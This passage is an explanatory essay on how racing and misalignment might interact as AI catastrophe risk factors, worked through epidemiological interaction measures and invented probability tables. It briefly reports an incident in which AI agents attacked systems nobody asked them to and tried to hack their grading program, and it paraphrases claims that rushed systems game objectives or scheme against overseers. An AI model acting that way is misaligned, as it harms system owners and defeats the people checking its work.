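# Additive and multiplicative interaction between AI risk factors

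## What it means for two AI risk factors to interact

Two conditions that each raise the chance of an AI catastrophe interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Racing and misalignment are such a pair. Racing is competition between AI developers or states that rewards speed at the expense of safety. Misalignment is an AI system having aims or dispositions that its developers did not intend. People who worry about AI often mention the two together. For example, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws warned of a catastrophe resulting from the laboratories' "rush to build highly capable AI systems before solving problems of alignment". For any given set of probabilities, whether the combination is worse than its parts depends on whether one compares the probabilities by subtraction or by division.

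Ratios and differences can rank the same effects in opposite orders. If racing raises the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.5% in one setting and from 20% to 28% in another, it multiplies the risk by five in the first and by only 1.4 in the second. But it adds 0.4 percentage points in the first and eight in the second. Racing is therefore far more dangerous in the first setting when measured by ratio, and twenty times more dangerous in the second when measured by difference.

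Subtracting one risk from another gives a risk difference, in percentage points, and dividing one by the other gives a risk ratio. Statisticians often use odds instead, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20% risk has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when the outcome is rare (5.02 against 5 when the risk rises from 0.1% to 0.5%) but differs more as the risk grows (1.56 against 1.4 when it rises from 20% to 28%).

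### Risk factors, and the argument over racing in 2026

A risk factor is a condition that changes the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one by itself. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term slightly more narrowly in writing about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) explain his usage in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*: a risk factor need not be an existential risk itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more probable or leaves people less able to respond to one. Their example is a war between great powers, which humanity might well survive but which could push states towards nuclear or biological weapons. In Ord's terms, misalignment would probably be a source of risk and racing a factor that acts on it. The wider definition treats the two alike, and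 swapping their labels doesn't change the calculations.

Misalignment can be present without a catastrophe. If it couldn't, there would be nothing to compare. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving the companies OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage, which is a claim about capability and misalignment combining.

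Racing is a current policy issue. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that includes risk assessments, evaluators embedded in the companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei opposes a pause, but he recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors. Anthropic has so far adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

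### Four probabilities

Two factors, each present or absent, make four situations, each with its own probability of catastrophe. These probabilities are usually written as p with two digits, where the first digit here stands for misalignment and the second for racing. The baseline risk, p00, is the probability with neither factor, p10 is the probability with misalignment only, p01 with racing only, and p11 with both. The catastrophe has to be the same event over the same period in all four situations.

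For a disease, each cell can come from counting people, such as the share of smokers who fell ill. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, in our one world, so a figure like 1.2% can't come from such a count. It could be a share of possible futures, meaning that of all the ways the coming decades might unfold from a start with racing developers and misaligned systems, 12 in 1,000 end in catastrophe. Or it could be a degree of belief, in which case someone who says 1.2% is as confident of catastrophe as of drawing a black ball from an urn that holds 12 black balls among 1,000. Ord's published estimates are closest to degrees of belief. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he asks readers not to take them as "completely objective". He also says that they should only convey the right order of magnitude.

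The probability is not fixed under either reading. Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. A table with four cells suits that view rather well. But the actual world is in only one cell at any moment, so the other three probabilities have to come from models, analogies or judgement.

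The two sets of numbers below are inventions, picked for easy arithmetic. They are nobody's estimate of anything.

| | Neither (p00) | Misalignment only (p10) | Racing only (p01) | Both (p11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk example (invented) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| High-risk example (invented) | 4% | 20% | 8% | 32% |

In the low-risk example, racing without misalignment raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is an increase of 0.1 percentage points, or a doubling. With misalignment, racing raises it from 0.3% to 1.2%, which is an increase of 0.9 percentage points, or a quadrupling. Racing therefore increases the risk more when AI systems are misaligned, in both absolute and relative terms.

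In the high-risk example, the additive and multiplicative measures of interaction give opposite results. Without misalignment, racing doubles the risk from 4% to 8%, an increase of 4 percentage points. With misalignment, racing raises the risk from 20% to 32%, which is an increase of 12 points but only a factor of 1.6. Misalignment therefore triples the effect of racing when that effect is measured as a difference, but weakens it when measured as a ratio. The same conflict appears in the effect of misalignment, which adds 16 points without racing and 24 with it, while its ratio falls from five to four.

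The joint risk expected without interaction depends on the scale. On the additive scale, it is the baseline risk plus the percentage points that each factor adds alone. On the multiplicative scale, it is the baseline risk multiplied by the risk ratio for each factor alone.

| | Actual joint risk | If points simply added | If ratios simply multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk example | 1.2% | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4% | 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6% |
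| High-risk example | 32% | 4 + 16 + 4 = 24% | 4 × 5 × 2 = 40% |

Which example shows the stronger interaction depends on how it is measured. By ratio, it is the low-risk example, where the joint risk is twice what multiplying predicts, compared with four-fifths in the high-risk example. In percentage points, it is the high-risk example, where the joint risk exceeds what adding predicts by 8 points, compared with 0.8 in the low-risk example. Epidemiologists have named indices for such gaps, and the gap in points is usually the one to look at when choosing where to intervene.

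These conclusions depend on fairly small differences. If the joint risk in the high-risk example had been 40% instead of 32%, the ratios would have multiplied exactly and there would have been no multiplicative interaction. Ord offers his figures as right to within an order of magnitude, a factor of ten, which is too imprecise to distinguish 32% from 40%.

### What "amplifying" leaves open

Writers on AI risk rarely estimate the risk for each combination of factors. They say that AI races exacerbate, magnify or amplify other dangers, but those verbs are consistent with several different sets of estimates.

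When one AI risk factor makes another more likely, the relation is called mediation, and it can raise the overall risk substantially without any interaction. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, distinguish the events that could end humanity, which are deployments of misaligned AI too powerful to stop, from the social conditions that "exacerbate the likelihood" of those events. The first condition they list is unsafe development races. They argue that teams in a race may divert resources from safety even when they know how hard alignment is, which makes them more likely to deploy a misaligned system without recognising it as one. Where racing acts by making misalignment more likely, its effect is mediated by misalignment. Suppose that catastrophe has a probability of 4% without misalignment and 20% with it, whether or not there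 is a race. The two factors then do not interact, but if racing raises the chance of misalignment from 25% to 75%, the overall risk still doubles, from 8% to 16%.

Critch and Krueger also make an argument that does imply interaction. Security measures are harder to put in place in a hurry, so a race makes it more likely that a dangerous system gets out against its developers' wishes. This can matter only if a misaligned system exists, so on its own it would raise p11 above p10 and leave p01 equal to p00, which is interaction on both the additive and multiplicative scales. The paper does not separate the two mechanisms numerically or name a scale, which is hardly necessary for its purpose of sorting research directions.

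Calling a risk factor a "multiplier" may not settle whether its effect is additive or multiplicative. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen propose that existing AI acts on known dangers by "magnifying the likelihood" of them, and they mention in passing a possible "multiplier effect" of disinformation and similar threats on other existential risks. They also describe two effects of an arms race. It tempts developers to cut corners, which could prove catastrophic if the habit lasts until they build artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. It also draws attention and money away from every other danger. Taken literally, a multiplier adds percentage points in proportion to the risk it multiplies. A factor that raised every risk by a tenth would add a full point to the one-in-ten chance that Ord gives to catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century, but only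 a hundredth of a point to a risk of one in a thousand.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen come close to this idea when they write that the importance of an AI impact depends on the magnitude of each risk factor and on how much each source contributes to the total. But they represent the relations as arrows in a diagram, and an arrow from arms races to unaligned AI could mean either that arms races add two percentage points to the risk or that they double it. They call deductions from the diagram "speculative at best" and suggest numerical estimates as future work.

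*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the broadest wording, arguing that competitive pressure and other "risk amplifiers" can "dramatically increase the likelihood and severity" of harm. It says racing worsens misalignment because hurried developers do less alignment research and less testing, which makes them more likely to deploy systems that game their objectives or scheme against their overseers. This could be mediation, if hurried developers create more such systems, or interaction, if they catch fewer of the ones that exist. It is probably some of each. A four-cell table can't show an effect on severity alone, because it holds the probability of one fixed outcome. If racing made a disaster worse without changing its probability, the effect would appear only in another table for the worse disaster.

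Grey and Segerie also suggest that the connections between risks help explain "why isolated safety measures often prove insufficient". Amplification alone would, if anything, make isolated measures more effective. In the high-risk example, with both factors present, ending only racing lowers the risk by 12 percentage points and ending only misalignment lowers it by 24. These reductions sum to 36 points, more than the 28-point excess over the baseline. With the other three cells held fixed, a larger joint risk means that each single measure achieves more. A single measure may still leave too much risk (20% if only racing ends), but that is because the other factor is dangerous on its own. Isolated measures achieve least when either factor is enough to cause the harm without the other, which is nearly the opposite of amplification.

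AI companies use similar language. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says automated AI research "could further amplify" other risks, and Amodei wrote in September that a race to the bottom "can make these risks more acute". Either phrase would be true of both invented examples.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses an additive scale. He considers a future in which AI causes a cluster of harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth, whose combined harm is "much greater than the sum" of what each would do in isolation. He attributes the excess to some harms weakening society's capacity to deal with the rest. For instance, inequality causes unrest, and repeated attacks use up the resources of governments and hospitals. Wealthy people whose money protects them from the damage have less reason to act, and disinformation makes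 it harder to agree on what the problem is. Bales grants that interactions can also reduce harm, since a dramatic accident might prompt regulation that prevents other harms. He sets such cases aside because he aims only to show that a bad scenario is plausible, not to forecast what will happen.

Racing is not on Bales's list of harms, and misalignment is on it only as a kind of accident. His claim also does not carry over directly to a four-cell table, because he compares expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm weighted by its probability. Suppose a society collapses once it suffers more than ten units of harm. If two shocks do six units each and twelve together, their harms only add, but the probability of collapse rises from zero with either shock alone to one with both, a very large interaction in percentage points. If the shocks instead do three units each and eight together,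 the combined harm exceeds the sum of the separate harms, as Bales describes, but the probability of collapse stays at zero.

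## The measures of interaction and how they are related

Additive interaction is the gap, in percentage points, between the actual joint risk and the joint risk that adding predicts. The additive prediction, p00 + (p10 - p00) + (p01 - p00), simplifies to p10 + p01 - p00. Subtracting that from p11 gives the interaction contrast (IC), a name that Howard and Webster (2012), in *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology*, associate with the epidemiologist James Koopman:

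IC = p11 - p10 - p01 + p00

IC is 0.8 points in the low-risk example and 8 points in the high-risk example. It can be rewritten as (p11 - p10) - (p01 - p00), which is the effect of racing with misalignment minus the effect of racing without it. It also equals the effect of misalignment with racing minus the effect of misalignment without it. In the high-risk example, these differences are 12 - 4 and 24 - 16, which both equal 8. On this scale, "racing makes misalignment more dangerous" and "misalignment makes racing more dangerous" are therefore the same claim.

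Multiplicative interaction is the actual joint risk divided by the joint risk that multiplying predicts:

RR11/(RR10 × RR01) = (p11 × p00)/(p10 × p01)

A value of one means that the risk ratios multiply. The measure is 2 in the low-risk example and 0.8 in the high-risk example. It is also symmetric. In the high-risk example, 1.6/2 = 0.8 for racing and 4/5 = 0.8 for misalignment.

### Indices built from risk ratios

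Some studies of disease yield ratios without the underlying risks, so IC cannot be calculated. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman devised indices that measure additive interaction from ratios alone. Skrondal (2003), in *Interaction as Departure from Additivity in Case-Control Studies*, credits Rothman's early papers with the synergy index, and his later work, including a 1986 textbook, with the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) and the attributable proportion.

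Dividing every term of IC by the baseline risk turns the probabilities into risk ratios, and the result is RERI:

RERI = IC/p00 = RR11 - RR10 - RR01 + 1

The synergy index, S, compares the joint excess over the baseline with the sum of the separate excesses:

S = (RR11 - 1)/((RR10 - 1) + (RR01 - 1))

In the high-risk example, the two factors add 28 points to the baseline together, and 16 and 4 points separately, so the synergy index S is 28/20, or 1.4. A value of 1 means that the effects add. The attributable proportion is RERI/RR11, which equals IC/p11. It is the share of the joint risk beyond what adding the effects predicts, here 8 points out of 32. A variant, RERI/(RR11 - 1), excludes the baseline from the denominator, which gives 8 points out of the 28-point excess. This variant always equals 1 - 1/S, so it provides no information beyond the synergy index.

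| Measure | Value if effects add | Low-risk example | High-risk example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive interaction (IC) | 0 | 0.8 points | 8 points |
| Multiplicative interaction | depends on the ratios | 2 | 0.8 |
| RERI | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Synergy index (S) | 1 | 3.67 | 1.4 |
| Attributable proportion | 0 | 67% | 25% |
| Variant of the attributable proportion | 0 | 73% | 29% |

When both factors raise the risk, all the additive indices give the same direction of interaction as IC, but they differ from it on size. IC is ten times larger in the high-risk example, while RERI is four times larger in the low-risk one, because RERI divides 8 points by a baseline of 4% in the first and 0.8 points by a baseline of 0.1% in the second. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, therefore recommend reading RERI for its sign and warn against comparing its size between groups with different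 baselines. Multiplying RERI by the baseline gives back the absolute risk due to interaction, as *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* notes, but for AI catastrophe the baseline is itself a guess. Even if somebody knew all three risk ratios exactly, a baseline uncertain by a factor of ten, the precision Ord offers, would leave IC uncertain by a factor of ten as well.

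Skrondal found a related problem within a single population. Suppose a third condition, such as a war, adds 4 percentage points to every probability in the high-risk example, making them 8%, 24%, 12% and 36%. IC is still 8 points, but RERI halves from 2 to 1 and the attributable proportion falls from 25% to 22%, although racing and misalignment combine in the same way as before. S stays at 1.4 because the added points cancel out, so Skrondal prefers it to RERI and the attributable proportion. That preference seems right for testing whether effects add, but S can't replace IC as a measure of size, because it would stay the same even if every excess over the baseline shrank to a tenth.

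### Why two effective factors always interact on some scale

Subtracting and adding RR10 × RR01 splits RERI into two parts:

RERI = (RR10 - 1)(RR01 - 1) + (RR11 - RR10 × RR01)

The second part is zero when there is no multiplicative interaction. What remains, multiplied by the baseline risk, is

IC = p00(RR10 - 1)(RR01 - 1)

This is zero only if one of the risk ratios is one, meaning that one of the factors has no effect by itself. If both factors have an effect and there is no multiplicative interaction, there must be additive interaction. By the same identity, if IC is zero, the two parts must cancel, so RR11 can't equal RR10 × RR01 unless one factor has no effect by itself. A factor that has no effect by itself but raises the risk in combination, like the hurried security in Critch and Krueger's argument, interacts on both scales.

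VanderWeele and Knol give a small table for each half of the proof. With probabilities of 2%, 4%, 5% and 10%, the risk ratios of 2 and 2.5 multiply exactly to 5, and IC is 3 points, which is 2 × 1 × 1.5. With 2%, 7%, 5% and 10%, the increases of 5 and 3 points add exactly to 8, and the multiplicative interaction is 0.57. They conclude that reporting an interaction on some unspecified scale is "relatively uninteresting", because it means only that both factors have some effect. Saying that racing and misalignment interact therefore adds almost nothing to saying that both matter, unless the statement includes at least a scale and a direction.

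The same formula gives the range of joint risks for which the interaction has opposite signs on the two scales. When both factors raise the risk, multiplying always predicts a higher joint risk than adding, and the predictions differ by p00(RR10 - 1)(RR01 - 1). The difference is only 0.2 points in the low-risk example, where the actual joint risk is well above both predictions, but 16 points in the high-risk example, where the actual joint risk is between them. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023), in *Interaction in Theory and in Practice*, draw this range as a shaded band and give an example inside it: a baseline risk of 1%, risks of 4% and 3% with one factor each, and a risk of 10% with both. Adding predicts 6% and multiplying predicts 12%, so the combination is synergistic on the additive scale and antagonistic on the multiplicative scale.

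Because of this band, some inferences hold in only one direction. Katsoulis, Gomes and Bamia (2020), in *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors*, prove that if the joint effect of two risk factors at least matches the multiplicative prediction, it exceeds the additive one, and that if it is no more than additive, it falls short of multiplicative. So if a forecaster believes that racing multiplies the danger of misalignment by the same factor as every other danger, that belief implies a positive IC, but a positive IC alone implies nothing about ratios.

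### Risks close to certainty

Constant risk ratios can predict impossible probabilities. Suppose the baseline and the two single-factor risks in the high-risk example were tripled to 12%, 60% and 24%. The risk ratios would still be five and two, but multiplying would now predict a joint risk of 120%. Since the real joint risk can't exceed 100%, the multiplicative interaction can't exceed 100/120, or 0.83. A value below one may then reflect only this ceiling. Kalilani and Atashili (2006), in *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios*, faced a simpler form of this limit. They gave each factor in their simulations a risk ratio of two, so they had to discard every baseline of 50% or more. Adding can also predict a risk above 100%, though it takes larger effects. For example, two factors that each add 50 points to a baseline of 10% would give 110%.

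Odds avoid the problem because they run from zero to infinity, and any odds convert back to a probability below one. For the tripled probabilities, the baseline odds are 0.136 and the odds ratios are 11 for misalignment and 2.32 for racing. Multiplying all three gives odds of 3.47, which is a probability of 77.6%. This is one reason statisticians usually model the odds. VanderWeele and Knol mention that models of the risks often fail to converge because they don't keep predictions between zero and one.

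Odds ratios diverge from risk ratios as risks grow, and the indices of additive interaction assume risk ratios. In the high-risk example, the odds ratios are 6 for misalignment, 2.09 for racing and 11.3 for both. Putting them into the RERI formula gives 4.2, more than double the true value of 2. Kalilani and Atashili examined this substitution in 100,000 simulated scenarios. It never turned a more-than-additive interaction into a less-than-additive one, or the reverse, but it did produce apparent interactions where there were none. If the risk is 30% with neither factor, 60% with either alone and 90% with both, the effects add exactly and the RERI is zero. But the odds ratios are 3.5, 3.5 and 21, which give an RERI of 15. The substitution is harmless for risks around a tenth of a percent, but unsuitable for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely than not.

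### Causes that act independently

*A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* (Fernandez-de-Cossio, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and Perera-Negrin, 2020) starts from the intuitive idea of two unrelated dangers, which neither the additive nor the multiplicative rule quite captures. It assumes that the outcome can come about through the first factor, the second factor, or everything else in the background, and that no route affects any other. The outcome then fails to occur only if all three routes fail.

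Let b be the chance that the background route does not lead to catastrophe, m the same chance for misalignment and r for racing. The chance of escaping is b with neither factor, m × b with misalignment only, r × b with racing only, and m × r × b with both. Multiplying the two middle expressions and dividing by b gives the last one, so the three unknown chances drop out and only the observable cells remain:

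1 - p11 = (1 - p10)(1 - p01)/(1 - p00)

In the high-risk example, the right-hand side is 0.80 × 0.92/0.96, or 0.767, so independent causes would produce a joint risk of 23.3%. The stated joint risk is 32%, almost nine percentage points higher. If these numbers were accurate, racing and misalignment would not be acting independently.

The prediction for independent causes is slightly below the 24% that adding gives, because adding double-counts the futures in which both routes would have led to catastrophe. The overlap is (p10 - p00)(p01 - p00)/(1 - p00), which is 0.7 points here and about 0.0002 points in the low-risk example. Toxicologists have used the version of this rule without a background risk for decades. *Assessing the Effect of Mycotoxin Combinations* dates it to 1939, when Bliss introduced it to predict what share of animals two unrelated poisons would kill together. Howard and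 Webster point out that for low risks the product term becomes negligible and the rule reduces to adding. That is the best justification for treating IC = 0 as the sign of unconnected causes, but it holds only when risks are low.

| Rule for predicting the joint risk | Low-risk example | High-risk example | High-risk example, other three cells tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent causes | 0.40% | 23.3% | 65.5% |
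| Points add | 0.40% | 24% | 72% |
| Odds ratios multiply | 0.60% | 34.3% | 77.6% |
| Risk ratios multiply | 0.60% | 40% | 120% |

When risks are low, the four rules give in effect only two different predictions, but as risks rise, all four differ. In the tripled version, two independent causes would have an IC of -6.5 points, the difference between 65.5% and 72%. If two independent causes each produce catastrophe with a probability of 60%, and there is no background risk, the joint risk is 84% and the IC is -36 points. The IC is negative because a catastrophe that both causes would produce can happen only once. A pessimist who reports a negative IC for racing and misalignment may believe only this, so the number is not evidence that one factor dampens the other.

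The rule for independent causes is also the multiplicative rule applied to escaping. With ratios, whether a pair of factors appears more or less dangerous than expected can depend on which outcome one counts. In the high-risk example, multiplying the risk ratios for catastrophe predicts a 40% chance of catastrophe, more than the actual 32%, so the pair appears less dangerous than expected. Multiplying the corresponding ratios for escape predicts a 76.7% chance of escape, more than the actual 68%, so the same pair appears more dangerous than expected. Nova, Fazia and Bernardinelli (2024), in *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors*, show that the additive measure does not have this ambiguity. Counting escapes instead of catastrophes changes the sign of IC, here from 8 to -8, but not its size.

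### Protective factors and matters of degree

The synergy index is easy to misread when a factor lowers the risk. The high-risk example shows this if we start from the world with both racing and misalignment, where the risk is 32%, and treat the removal of each as a protective factor. IC is 4 - 8 - 20 + 32, still 8 points. But the risk ratios are now 0.25 for ending misalignment, 0.625 for ending racing and 0.125 for ending both, so S falls from 1.4 to 0.78, below one, even though the four probabilities are the same. The denominator of S is now negative, which reverses the meaning of the comparison with one. Relabelling only one factor, so that the pair is misalignment and the absence of racing, changes the sign of IC.

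Both values of S are arithmetically correct. The value of 0.78 (28/36) correctly shows that the two protections overlap, but reading it by the rule for harmful factors can mislead. VanderWeele and Knol recommend recoding the factors so that neither is protective in the absence of the other. Katsoulis and colleagues insist on the same step and show that skipping it can lead to an impossible result. If two drugs each cut the risk of heart disease by 75%, a RERI of zero would require a combined risk ratio of -0.5.

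Nova and colleagues prefer to keep the natural labels and reverse the sign of the measure. They define the relative risk reduction due to interaction as minus RERI, so a positive value means that two protections together reduce risk by more than the sum of their separate reductions. They illustrate it with trials of statins and blood-pressure drugs, in which the combination prevented about 4 more major cardiovascular events per 1,000 people than the sum of the separate effects predicts, although the confidence interval included zero. Their convention suits a discussion of safety measures better, provided everyone in the discussion uses it.

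Racing and misalignment are also matters of degree, and a table with two levels of each leaves out the levels in between. Suppose that, without misalignment, the risk is 4% with no racing, 8% with moderate racing and 16% with intense racing, and that with misalignment the figures are 20%, 32% and 36%. Going from no racing to moderate racing, IC is 12 - 4 = 8 points. Going from moderate to intense racing, it is 4 - 8 = -4 points. From the same figures, one analyst could therefore report synergy and another antagonism because they chose different cut-offs for what counts as a race. VanderWeele and Knol warn more generally that, for graded factors, the sign of the additive measure can vary with the levels compared.

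Howard and Webster trace part of the trouble to the shape of the dose-response relation. In a thought experiment known as the sham combination, the two "agents" are two doses of one substance. If one unit causes a risk of 1% and two units cause a risk of 4%, with no background risk, then IC is 2 points and the substance interacts with itself. Epidemiologists who define interaction as departure from additivity have to accept this result for any dose-response relation that is not a straight line. Many toxicologists find it absurd and use a different rule for agents that act in similar ways, adding the doses before working out the risk. If a second rival raises the risk by more than the first did, a positive IC between two sources of competitive pressure may show only that the dose-response curve bends upwards.

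### Crossover interaction

A crossover interaction occurs when a factor raises the risk in one situation and lowers it in another. Suppose that racing raises the risk from 20% to 32% when systems are misaligned, but lowers it from 4% to 2% when they are not, perhaps because rival developers with sound systems keep one another in check. The risk difference for racing is then 12 points with misalignment and -2 points without it, and the risk ratios are 1.6 and 0.5. IC is 14 points and the multiplicative interaction is 3.2. The interaction has the same direction on the odds scale and on any other scale that rises with probability, because racing still raises the risk in one situation and lowers it in the other. *Annual Research Review*, which deals with the development of autism and similar conditions, identifies this pattern as the exception to the rule that the direction of an interaction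 can change with the scale.

Agreement between the additive and multiplicative scales is a weaker property. Both scales show a positive interaction in the low-risk example, but another scale shows none. On that scale, the probabilities 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 1.2% have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Racing then adds one unit with or without misalignment, and misalignment adds two units with or without racing. Nobody would choose this scale for a practical purpose, since it gives the step from 0.3% to 1.2% the same weight as the step from 0.1% to 0.2%. But the example shows that only a crossover is independent of scale in the strict sense. Without a crossover, calling racing and misalignment synergistic requires a reason for caring about the scale.

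### Three or more factors

The interaction between racing and misalignment may depend on a third condition. Amodei's remark that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could have done catastrophic damage suggests that capability could be that condition. Suppose that the risk is 10% when highly capable systems are misaligned and there is a race, and 1% in every other situation. Among less capable systems, all four cells of the table for racing and misalignment contain 1%, so IC is zero. Among highly capable systems, IC is 9 percentage points. An analyst who studied only the less capable systems would correctly find an IC of zero for them, but would be wrong to conclude that it is also zero for highly capable ones.

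Katsoulis and colleagues extend RERI to such cases. With a third digit for the third factor, their total RERI compares the joint excess with the three separate ones:

Total RERI = RR111 - RR100 - RR010 - RR001 + 2

The total mixes interactions between pairs with whatever appears only when all three factors are present. To isolate the three-way part, they subtract the RERI of each pair in the absence of the remaining factor, which leaves

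Three-way RERI = RR111 - RR110 - RR101 - RR011 + RR100 + RR010 + RR001 - 1

In the capability example both are 9, because no pair interacts when the remaining factor is absent. The two can also differ in sign, and the total can be zero because the pairwise and three-way interactions cancel out.

Their worked example used data on 15,903 Greek women to estimate how obesity, smoking and poor adherence to a Mediterranean diet combine to affect mortality, with ratios of death rates in place of risk ratios. When the third factor was absent, the combined effect of each pair was slightly less than additive, with RERIs of -0.30, -0.23 and -0.25. The three-way RERI was 1.98, which brought the total to 1.20. For diet and obesity, the RERI was -0.30 among women who did not currently smoke and 1.11 among those who did. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the total runs from -0.43 to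 2.82. Even so, the pattern suggests that studying factors in pairs can mislead, because three studies of two factors each, done among people without the third, would all have pointed towards mild antagonism.

The same decomposition works for any number of factors. *Quantifying and estimating additive measures of interaction from case-control data* (2017) develops a version for odds ratios, writing them as a sum of separate effects and interaction terms of each order, and applies it to three risk factors for multiple sclerosis in 6,265 patients and 8,401 controls. But each further factor doubles the number of probabilities needed, so three factors need eight and five need 32.

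## Why absolute differences usually decide where to intervene

The expected benefit of an action against a catastrophe is the reduction in its probability multiplied by the harm the catastrophe would do. If two equally costly actions address the same catastrophe, the harm is the same, so the better action is the one that lowers the probability by more percentage points. In the high-risk example with both factors present, ending racing lowers the risk from 32% to 20%. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that saves 960 million lives in expectation. The risk ratio of 1.6 isn't enough to calculate this benefit, because a fall from 0.032% to 0.02% has the same ratio but would save only 960,000 lives in expectation.

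VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a drug in short supply. It raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another, so a hundred doses cure three extra people in the first group and five in the second. But the ratio of cure rates is 2.5 in the first group and 2.25 in the second, so a doctor who went by ratios would treat the first group and cure two fewer people. If the last cure rate is 10% instead of 9%, as in their table with no multiplicative interaction, the ratios are equal, but a hundred doses still cure six extra people in the second group and three in the first. IC is positive in both versions (2 points and 3 points), which is enough to identify the second group as the better one to treat.

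VanderWeele and Knol credit the argument to papers by Blot and Day (1979), Saracci (1980), and Rothman, Greenland and Walker (1980). They also find the conflict in real data, including data on asbestos and smoking. Another of their cases concerns the contraceptive pill and a mutation called factor V Leiden, which raises the risk of blood clots about sevenfold. The pill multiplies the risk by roughly the same factor in women with and without the mutation. Because carriers start with about seven times the risk, the pill causes about seven times as many extra clots per woman among them, so the mutation matters to a woman's decision about taking it.

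### From patients to possible futures

For AI catastrophe, the groups to compare are developers, countries or scenarios rather than patients. A regulator with one team of inspectors must choose which developer to inspect, and a government with limited influence must choose which rival to negotiate with. In the high-risk example, ending racing lowers the risk by 12 percentage points if systems are misaligned and by 4 if they are not, although the risk ratio for racing is larger in the second case (2 against 1.6). If a plan to end racing could work in only one of these scenarios, its designers should prepare for misalignment unless they think its probability is below 25%. At 25%, the expected reduction is the same for either choice, since a quarter of 12 equals three-quarters of 4.

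Nobody can choose which scenario is real, so a general plan against racing has to be judged by its average effect. Suppose the chance of misalignment is 50% whether or not there is a race. Ending racing then lowers the overall risk from 20% to 12%, and this 8-point reduction is the plain average of the 12-point and 4-point reductions in the two scenarios. The plain average of the two risk ratios is 1.8, but the overall ratio is 20/12, or 1.67. Averaging the ratios gives 1.67 only if the misaligned scenario gets five times the weight of the other, because its risk without racing is five times as high.

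An overall odds ratio can fall outside the range of the odds ratios in the separate scenarios. In the same example, the odds ratio for racing is 2.09 without misalignment and 1.88 with it, but 1.83 overall. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) shows that a population's risk difference is always the average of the differences in its parts, weighted by their size. The risk ratio needs weights that depend on the baseline risks, and no such weights work for the odds ratio in general. This is a practical reason to work in percentage points when it is unclear which scenario is real.

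### When remedies overlap

In the high-risk example, the separate benefits of ending misalignment and ending racing (24 and 12 points) exceed the 28 points saved by ending both. The excess of 8 points is IC, and the same holds for any four probabilities:

(p11 - p01) + (p11 - p10) - (p11 - p00) = p11 - p10 - p01 + p00 = IC

Nova and colleagues use the same identity for drugs. The joint reduction in risk equals the sum of the separate reductions minus the additive interaction. When IC is positive, the subtraction corrects for double counting. Eight points of the risk exist only because racing and misalignment occur together. Ending either one removes those points, so they count towards the benefit of each remedy, but ending both removes them only once.

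When two factors reinforce each other, their remedies therefore partly substitute for each other. Ending racing lowers the risk by 4 points instead of 12 if misalignment has already ended, and ending misalignment lowers it by 16 instead of 24 if racing has already ended. In the extreme case where neither factor does any harm without the other, either remedy alone removes all the added risk and the second has no further effect.

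This matters for budgets. Suppose that ending racing costs $50 billion, ending misalignment costs $150 billion, and a government values each percentage point of reduction in risk at $10 billion.

| Remedy | Points saved | Value | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End racing | 12 | $120 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| End misalignment | 24 | $240 billion | $150 billion | $90 billion |
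| End both | 28 | $280 billion | $200 billion | $80 billion |

The best plan is to end misalignment and tolerate the race, even though ending racing saves more points per dollar when each remedy is considered alone. Once misalignment has ended, ending racing would remove the remaining 4 points, which is worth $40 billion but costs $50 billion. If two agencies each compared their own project with the present situation, they would fund both and do $10 billion worse than the best plan. But if the government has only $50 billion to spend, ending racing is the only remedy it can afford in full.

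Money usually buys a better chance of success, not success itself. Let x be the chance that a programme ends misalignment and y the chance that another ends racing, and suppose the two programmes succeed or fail independently. The remaining risk in percentage points is then

32 - 24x - 12y + 8xy

Suppose a budget could buy either a certain end to racing or a 50% chance of ending misalignment. Either saves 12 points on average. Splitting the money equally buys a 25% chance of ending misalignment and a 50% chance of ending racing, which saves 6 + 6 - 1 = 11 points. The one point is lost because there is a 12.5% chance that both programmes succeed, in which case their benefits overlap. A positive IC is therefore a mild reason to concentrate a budget on one problem. Diminishing returns are a reason to split it, and they could easily outweigh a loss of one point in 12 if the first dollars spent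 on each problem achieve much more than the last.

### Independent risks and the total

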